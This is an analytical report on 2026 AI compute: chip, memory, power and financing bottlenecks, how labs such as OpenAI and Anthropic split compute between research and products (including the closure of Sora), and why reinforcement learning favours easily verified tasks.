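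METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records in the NanoGPT contest and a similar one for image recognition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found no clear acceleration in either, although AI had contributed to recent records in both. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had clearly sped up. A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the difference, because training runs in the two contests take only minutes. The AI agents' limits seem a more likely cause, and better models could remove those limits even if the supply of compute stayed the same.

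### What the companies report

OpenAI's researchers have rapidly increased their use of coding agents. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as putting the median researcher's use at about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August, and guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that usage has recently doubled about once a month. The research organization now gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

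These figures measure how much AI labor OpenAI uses, not how much research it produces. Only a tiny share of the agents' output is high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

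In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately, which gives some idea of how scarce chips were. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, but this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, since a company that has already paid for its chips will prefer almost any use to leaving them idle.

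Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code.

A month later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements could both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to maintain a steady pace. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal company report, while the interview gives one executive's judgment. But if Google's use of agents took off as late as OpenAI's did, in the summer of 2026,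 an October report would have been too early to show much of the effect.

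## What limits the supply of compute?

Better data and more researchers can only partly make up for scarce compute, so AI progress also depends on how fast the industry can supply more of it. A working AI chip needs a processor, memory, a building and electricity. Extra supply of one can't replace another, so whichever is scarcest limits the total supply of compute. Developers also need permission to build and funding.

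| Stage | Main suppliers | Time needed to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging processors | TSMC | About 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4 to 5 to build a new one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | New plants reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Data centers | Cloud companies and specialist builders such as Crusoe | 1 to 2 years, and about 2 for a gigawatt site |
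| Electricity | Utilities and power plant owners | 2 to 3 years for a very large plant |

Most of these times are estimates Epoch AI made in 2025. The dates for memory are a forecast by Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, cited in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026).

### Processors and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI chips. It also packages many of them, which means mounting the processor and its memory on a base that connects the two. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed a rival packaging technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because it would meet some of the demand.

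TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but this will add little capacity soon. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. In TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, he said the company was building nearly 20 plants. Its new 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan will start volume production between early 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting older equipment to 3-nanometer production. It also expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest kind, in 2027.

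*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described manufacturing equipment as scarce. Much of that equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. The world's stock of AI compute could triple in 2025 partly because chips improved and partly because AI chips took over factory space that had been used for other products. That second source of growth is running out. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones made up 21%. If revenue roughly tracks capacity, giving all the remaining capacity to high-performance computing would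 increase its output by less than half. Further growth would have to come from new plants and better chips.

### Memory

Memory was probably the tightest part of the supply chain in late 2026. SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of its earnings call. The company had effectively sold all its DRAM, the type of memory that AI chips use, through 2029. This included high-bandwidth memory and counted orders still under negotiation, but signed contracts already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that 14 customers had signed contracts, usually for five years and with deposits.

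Some of these customers have been moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. SK hynix explained that they were spreading limited memory over more processors. That is fairly strong evidence that memory was scarcer than processors, since a customer short of processors would want each one to have as much memory as possible.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory because manufacturers moved production lines to the high-bandwidth kind. Herbst reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory modules, couldn't get all the chips it had contracts for, so it bought more on the open market at 30% to 50% above the contract price. AI companies are outbidding phone makers for memory, much as they have taken factory space at TSMC, and the research firm IDC expects smartphone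 shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026.

High prices should encourage manufacturers to build more plants, but Shih warns that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. SK hynix plans to construct new factory buildings early but equip them in stages, as demand appears. This protects the company if demand falls, but supply will lag if demand keeps rising. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

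### Buildings, power and local consent

SK hynix also forecast that the power secured by large cloud companies would more than double in 2027, while the DRAM market would grow by only about a quarter. If so, developers will have enough power for new chips before they have enough memory to build them. SK hynix sells memory, so it has an interest in predicting a shortage, and the supply of DRAM for AI can grow faster than the total market. But TSMC, which sells processors, reached a similar conclusion about power. It sent teams to inspect American data centers and their electricity supplies, and found the cloud companies well prepared. TSMC has good reason to check carefully, because it would lose a lot of money if it built plants for chips that nobody could power.

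Uko's report that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for small sites because gigawatt projects were late suggests the opposite. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different periods. A late building keeps a developer from using chips it could have had this quarter, while a memory shortage limits how many chips anyone can install next year.

Construction times vary a lot. SpaceXAI finished the original Colossus data center in 122 days, although such sites usually take one to two years. Epoch AI notes that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and it assumes that AI companies will build at the faster end of that range.

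Local opposition could slow data center construction later in the decade. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers on ballots in ten states on November 3, 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry on almost all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

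These votes barely affect the current shortage. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so one that voters blocked in November 2026 would mostly have added compute from late 2028. Developers can try other towns, and the places that held votes were probably those where opposition was already organized. Still, such a lopsided result suggests that developers will spend more time finding sites.

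### Paying for it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that spending on AI chips and data centers would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Suppliers help finance some of their customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

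By October, investors were worried about rising interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off. Asian chip shares fell sharply as a result, and SK hynix stopped considering a share sale for its subsidiary Solidigm. But TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for its customers' finances. So money was not the tightest constraint in late 2026, though it could become the tightest faster than any other constraint could, because investors can change their minds in a few weeks.

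### The shortage of 2026

By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones appear. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff at several leading AI companies worried they had bought too little compute. Some companies had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough chips, energy or data center space. A few months earlier, the common worry had been that AI companies were spending too much.

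In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, the parent company of its competitor SpaceXAI. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes. At the 2024 price of $2 an hour for an H100, this would rent about 860,000 H100e. Colossus 1 has around 300,000, so Anthropic agreed to pay well above the 2024 price unless it also got a large part of Colossus 2. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

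By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. In its prospectus, published that month, Anthropic reported commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. Forlini breaks this down into $417 billion for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take about 14 years to spend the total.

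Anthropic also plans to lease data centers more directly. It will pay partners $125.2 billion in rent over five years for land, power and buildings. If the total above leaves out both these leases and the SpaceX deals, Anthropic's commitments come to between $788 billion and $813 billion. That would explain why Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the same prospectus.

The leases would make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute. All three have invested in Anthropic and compete with it, and the prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first in a shortage. Anthropic has also spent years on software that lets it move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can use whichever are available.

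### Why companies buy too little

Developers have to order large amounts of compute a year or two before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, to $9 billion. Even a planner who expected that pace to continue would have predicted about $16 billion by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30 billion, so the planner would have prepared for about half of the demand.

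Ordering much more compute than the demand forecast calls for is risky. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. If every extra dollar of compute earned the same as long as customers wanted it, buying a dollar too little would forgo $1.07 of profit, and buying a dollar too much would waste $1. The most profitable order would then have about a 52% chance of meeting demand (1.07/2.07), so the company would run short nearly half the time even if it knew the exact odds of each level of demand.

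This calculation leaves out two things. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so a missing chip probably costs more in lost sales than the average figure, which is a reason to order more. But a company with commitments of this size could go bankrupt if demand fell short of expectations, whereas a shortage would only slow its growth.

TSMC asks its customers how many chips they will need, then makes its own, lower estimate and builds for that. It does this because each customer plans to win a large share of the market, and they can't all succeed. As Wei put it in July, "all the truth together is not a truth." The lower estimate works well if some customers grow at the expense of others, but it leaves everyone short of chips when the whole market grows faster than expected.

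Higher prices don't fully resolve the shortage either. Wei ruled out raising prices fourfold or fivefold, as memory makers have done, because that would drive some customers out of business. So TSMC has to decide with its customers who gets which chips, instead of automatically selling to the highest bidder.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total has grown because other companies used most of that total. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems such as Instagram's, served cloud customers, or trained and ran other companies' models.

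Epoch AI asks what would happen if the two companies started with 20%, quadrupled their compute every year, and the world's stock tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year, so after t years it would be

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% in five, and would hit the 100% limit after about five years and seven months. Starting from 15% delays each of these dates by exactly one year. The limit comes sooner if the frontier developers at Google, Meta and SpaceX are included, because the five developers together already had roughly 35% to 45%. If they all grew at the same pace, their combined share would reach 100% in about three years.

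Growth would probably slow before that. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, and both earn money from advertising systems that run on it. To get those chips, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay more than the owners could make by using them. OpenAI seems to expect some slowing. It forecasts that its data center capacity will be in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

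Once the leading developers use nearly all the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Chip performance per dollar has been growing about 1.49-fold a year, so quadrupling the world's compute annually would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise about that much for AI infrastructure in early 2024, but investors and chip makers didn't take the proposal seriously. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale would be possible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

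Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep working with the compute they had.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Growth in compute could slow even while the leading companies still have room to expand, because larger purchases take longer to deliver. Epoch AI made this argument in a 2025 essay on lead times, the time from planning a project to using it. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion may require new power plants and take two to three years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry would need new factories, which take four to five years.

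Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund part of it, wait to see whether it makes money, and then decide on the next part. The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in project scale.

When the essay appeared, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have $1 trillion worth in a little over five years, around 2030. But if a 2.2-fold increase takes one year at $15 billion, two years at $150 billion and nearly three at $1 trillion, reaching $1 trillion takes about ten years, which is how Epoch AI arrives at 2035. Epoch AI says it is also plausible that the time needed for a 2.2-fold increase grows by only four months with each tenfold increase in compute. By the same calculation, that would move the date to around 2032.

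So far, spending has grown faster than the essay predicted. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and 2.2-fold growth would have taken this to about $29 billion by mid-2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's long contracts also look very different from the cautious, step-by-step investment Epoch AI predicted. Further up the supply chain, analysts keep raising their forecasts of TSMC's 2027 investment, which now average $75 billion.

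This is good evidence against the idea that investors would hold back at this scale. It is weaker evidence about lead times, because much of the compute that arrived in 2026 had been ordered earlier. If Epoch AI is right about the delays, they should affect deliveries over the next few years, and a memory shortage that lasts until 2030 would fit that prediction well. When prices are rising, spending also grows faster than compute, because part of the extra money covers higher memory prices and rents.

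## How do AI companies divide the compute they have?

A company that can't get as much compute as it wants has to decide which projects go without it. In a transcript reposted by Versolexis, Brockman recalls his team asking, around the launch of ChatGPT, how much compute OpenAI should buy. He answered "All of it," and he expected demand to exceed whatever the company built.

Economic theory offers a rule for dividing something scarce: keep moving it between uses until the last unit earns the same in each. If one more chip would earn more in a coding product than the chatbot would lose by giving it up, the company should move it. Suppose use i produces value V_i(x_i) from x_i units of compute, and the company has a fixed total. The combined value is highest when

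V_i′(x_i) = λ

for every use that gets any compute. V_i′ is the value of one more unit in that use, and λ is what an extra unit would be worth to the company as a whole. A use whose first unit is worth less than λ gets nothing.

### An invented example

The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical company with ten equal blocks of chips. It shows how many millions of dollars a month each additional block would add in each use.

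| Use | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Coding agent | 120 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| Video product | 45 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Research (a guess) | 100 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 40 |

The ten most valuable blocks go to the coding agent (four), research (four) and the chatbot (two), so the video product gets none. If a block costs $30 million a month to rent, one block of video would make a $15 million profit, but the same chips earn at least $50 million elsewhere. That $50 million is the opportunity cost of the video product, meaning the value of the best alternative use of its compute.

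Average earnings per block can mislead here. The chatbot's two blocks average $75 million each, slightly more than research's four, but a third chatbot block would earn only $40 million.

The company can estimate the first three rows from its sales, but the research row is mostly guesswork. If research is worth half as much as the company thinks, the best division gives research two blocks instead of four. One of the other two goes to the chatbot, which then has three, and one goes to the video product. So the decision to close a product can depend on an estimate of research's value that nobody can check.

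The value of research is hard to estimate because it arrives months later, many experiments fail, and a success improves several products. Some of that value also goes to competitors, who can copy what worked without repeating the failed experiments.

### How much goes to research

Figures for four companies give an idea of the actual division. Research compute here includes both final training runs and experiments.

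| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | – | More than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under $3 billion | More than half |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
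| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figures for the other three companies come from Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending, and Anthropic's 2026 figures come from Downing.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 split from press reports of the company's training costs and profit margin, and calls the result somewhat speculative. Anthropic's later filings allow a partial check. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach the estimated $6.8 billion for the year, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is between the roughly $2.0 billion it spent in the quarter before and the $3.4 billion it spent in the quarter after. The total therefore looks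 right, though the split could still be wrong.

If the split is also roughly right, the share of compute that serves customers fell from about 40% in 2025 to under a third in early 2026, while sales grew. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier and its compute spending was 3.8 times as high.

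Only a small part of research compute goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose what they spent on research compute, but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of operations in each model's final training run. They calculated the chip-hours the run needed and multiplied by a rental price. For ordinary training, they assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Those ranges alone put the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter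 later, because developers pay for a model's research before releasing it.

The estimated share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. If it cost $51 million, the share is about half. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is too low because the research total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

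These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

To estimate how well researchers can replace compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. In the OpenAI figure, everything other than final training runs costs about nine times as much as the final runs. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since many experiments are themselves training runs, but it shows how uncertain their assumption was.

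Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to tell whether Denain and Wu were right.

### Who decides at OpenAI

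According to Brockman, senior leaders at OpenAI split the company's compute between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips from one project to another.

This means no one has to compare each experiment with each product, but it makes the first split very important. If the invented company's leaders gave half the blocks to research, the fifth research block would add $40 million, when it would add $50 million if it went to the coding agent. The research heads couldn't correct this, however well they divided their half.

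The small team has an easier problem because it can see which projects are waiting for chips. Some evidently were waiting when OpenAI restricted work on Astra. Closing a whole product is a decision for a company's leaders, and OpenAI's leaders decided to close one in March 2026.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that generates video from text, in February 2024. In September 2025 it released an app in which people could put themselves into short videos and share them. The app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

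Interest in Sora soon faded. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. Kotaku, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the app peaked at about a million daily users before falling below 500,000.

In March 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI would stop offering products based on its video models. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the closure covered the app, the website and the developer version. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, citing the Journal, adds that OpenAI also dropped plans for video in ChatGPT. The Disney deal ended before any money changed hands.

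OpenAI said it wanted to focus its staff and computing resources more narrowly. Its Sora research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. According to The Decoder's summary of a later Journal account, competition from Anthropic pushed OpenAI to move compute to coding, business products and agents, and OpenAI canceled training runs for new video models. Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, citing the same account, says OpenAI acted to free compute for products based on its next model, code-named Spud, rather than because of the Sora app's costs or copyright problems.

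Estimates of how much compute the app used differ by a factor of 15. The Journal reported a loss of about $1 million a day, citing one person familiar with the matter. Sacra puts the cost at $15 million a day, which the newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces to a Forbes estimate for peak usage. The newsletter also cites a Cantor Fitzgerald analyst's estimate that a ten-second video took 40 minutes of chip time and cost $1.30, or $1.95 per chip-hour, which is a normal rental price.

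The lower figure is much easier to believe. At $1.30 per video, $15 million a day would pay for 11.5 million videos, or more than 11 for each daily user even at the app's peak. Free users could make only about five a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 videos, or about 1.5 for each of 500,000 users. Videos made outside the app would raise the total somewhat.

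At $1.95 an hour per chip, $1 million a day rents about 21,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so closing the app would have freed only about 1% of its compute, or 18% on the $15 million estimate. Even 21,000 H100s would be enough to repeat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B training run in about two months. The canceled training runs may have freed more compute, but nobody has published their size.

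Sora is a good example of opportunity cost, but a weak example of a chip shortage forcing a company to close a product. A popular app using 1% of the compute would probably have survived, but Sora was shrinking, losing money and attracting copyright complaints. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept it if chips had been plentiful.

MiniMax had good reason to treat video differently, since its Hailuo video products brought in 32.7% of its revenue in 2025. They may also have accounted for about half of its spending on final training runs.

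### Limits on customers

Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, and in 2026 it reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. In the first half of that year, serving customers took under a third of its compute, so each dollar spent on this brought in at least $5.46 in revenue. That seems to suggest that Anthropic should have moved chips from research to serving more people.

But $5.46 is an average, and extra usage by customers who hit their quotas may have been worth much less. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface pay for every token. Subscribers get a set allowance for a fixed fee, which starts at $20 a month for an individual. Letting them use more at busy times uses compute and brings in nothing immediately. Subscriptions supplied only 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

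Quotas can make a company lose revenue later if annoyed subscribers leave. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic's limits frustrated many customers. Forrester also expects investors to push Anthropic to charge more, because the company was still subsidizing some usage.

Limiting use only at peak hours makes sense because a company needs enough chips for its busiest moment, and some of those chips are used less the rest of the day. Anthropic also discounts work that can wait, which encourages customers to shift their demand without a quota.

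### Companies with other businesses

Google and Meta have to divide compute between their AI laboratories and much older businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. That half includes running Gemini, Google's own model, for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that work related to DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, or about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. So although Google owns more AI chips than any other company, DeepMind may have had no more compute than OpenAI.

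Some of the half that goes to Google's cloud business serves DeepMind's competitors. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google hosting. Google has to choose between steady revenue from renting out compute and a possible lead in AI, though it also owns a stake in Anthropic and profits if Anthropic does well.

Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Late that year, Meta made frontier AI a priority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute," and Meta began renting large amounts from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had about a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the 2.3 million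 that Meta owned.

The equal-return rule is hard to apply at Meta because the return on recommendation systems is much easier to measure than the return on frontier models. Meta can try a better recommendation system on some of its users and see within weeks whether they spend more time on Instagram. It can't measure the return on a frontier model that quickly, because the model may take years to pay off. Zuckerberg's decision to favor frontier AI anyway looks more like a bet on future returns than a response to current earnings.

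SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor, presumably because Anthropic could earn more with the chips than SpaceXAI could. The deal gave Anthropic computing capacity equal to nearly half of the 615,000 H100 equivalents SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But SpaceXAI was also expanding Colossus 2, so it didn't have to shrink its own research for long.

### Present and future revenue

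Current revenue seems to explain which products get compute better than it explains how much compute goes to research. OpenAI closed a shrinking video app and favored coding products, which customers were paying for. But Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in a half-year when its revenue was $27 million. It could do so only because investors expected much larger revenue later.

For a leading developer, research is partly a way to protect the revenue it already has. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). This suggests that customers switch quickly to newer models, and some would presumably switch to a competitor with a better one. It doesn't mean that 80% of revenue would vanish after six months without research, because customers might have kept using the older models if there had been nothing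 newer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a stronger claim, that Anthropic's central plan is to build AI that improves AI and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Anthropic told investors it wants to improve its ratio of revenue to compute spending, according to Forlini. The ratio fell from just over 2 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The revenue added per extra dollar of compute spending fell more sharply. Between the first and second quarters, compute spending rose by about $2.2 billion and revenue by $6.8 billion, or $3.15 of new revenue for each extra dollar. Between the second and third, spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or $1.25 for each. Anthropic said its profit margin fell mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

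Even these figures can't show whether Anthropic divided its compute well. They combine research with serving customers, and research done in one quarter mostly earns its return in later ones. The theory that companies divide compute according to expected revenue is also hard to test, because almost any division fits it if a company expects enough revenue from research.

Companies may also have aims other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows its directors to give compute to work that earns little, such as safety research, but doesn't set an amount.

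Some work of this kind needs hardly any compute. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The agents used 210 million tokens. At $50 per million, the highest token price Sacra lists, a customer would have paid at most $10,500, excluding the cost of training the model and any laboratory work.

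The published accounts separate spending on research compute from spending on compute for serving customers, but they don't break research down by subject. An outsider can estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, but not how much of it went to programming, mathematics or biology.

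## Why does compute buy more progress on some problems than on others?

A developer that wants better AI for chemistry can put more compute into general training, which should improve chemistry along with everything else. It can also use the compute to have a model practice chemistry problems or work on a single open question. How much progress each option brings depends largely on how quickly someone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

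### General training lifts most skills together

Extra compute for pre-training tends to improve many skills at once, because the training text covers many subjects. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that does well in one field therefore usually does well in others.

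Some of this agreement is automatic, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. The correlations also don't explain why skills rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two possible explanations. A single underlying ability may drive most skills, so that a developer has to raise them together. Or the skills may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In the first case, a developer can do little to speed up progress in chemistry relative to law. In the second, each skill arrives when a developer funds work on it.

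The benchmark scores fit both explanations. One general factor accounts for about half of their variation, and a second, much smaller factor mostly separates Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were unusually good as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which evidently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics too. Epoch AI treats that as weak evidence that the skills are partly separate.

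Since late 2024, developers have added a lot of training that they can aim at particular skills. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Much of reasoning models' advantage comes from reinforcement learning.

### Practice with automatic checks

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training loop:

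1. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If four were right, each of those scores +0.75 and each of the others −0.25.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
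5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, because every score is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts, but at a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 1.6%. Practice therefore helps most on tasks the model already manages occasionally, and pre-training largely determines which tasks those are.

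The loop also needs a fast check. The AI researcher Jason Wei made this point in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Wei lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
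- The check can rank solutions as better or worse instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku has most of these properties, since it takes a while to solve and a moment to check. A new diet has almost none of them, because it is easy to propose but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

The speed of the check matters so much because the rounds of training happen one after another. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 rounds. If each round had to wait for a two-week laboratory experiment, the run would take over 280 years, however many chips or laboratories the developer had. Their method lets the model's attempts lag up to eight rounds behind the training, but the run would still take about 35 years.

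Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few such tasks for comparison. Wei's explanation, that a network learns most from many quick and accurate signals, is more convincing than the benchmark evidence.

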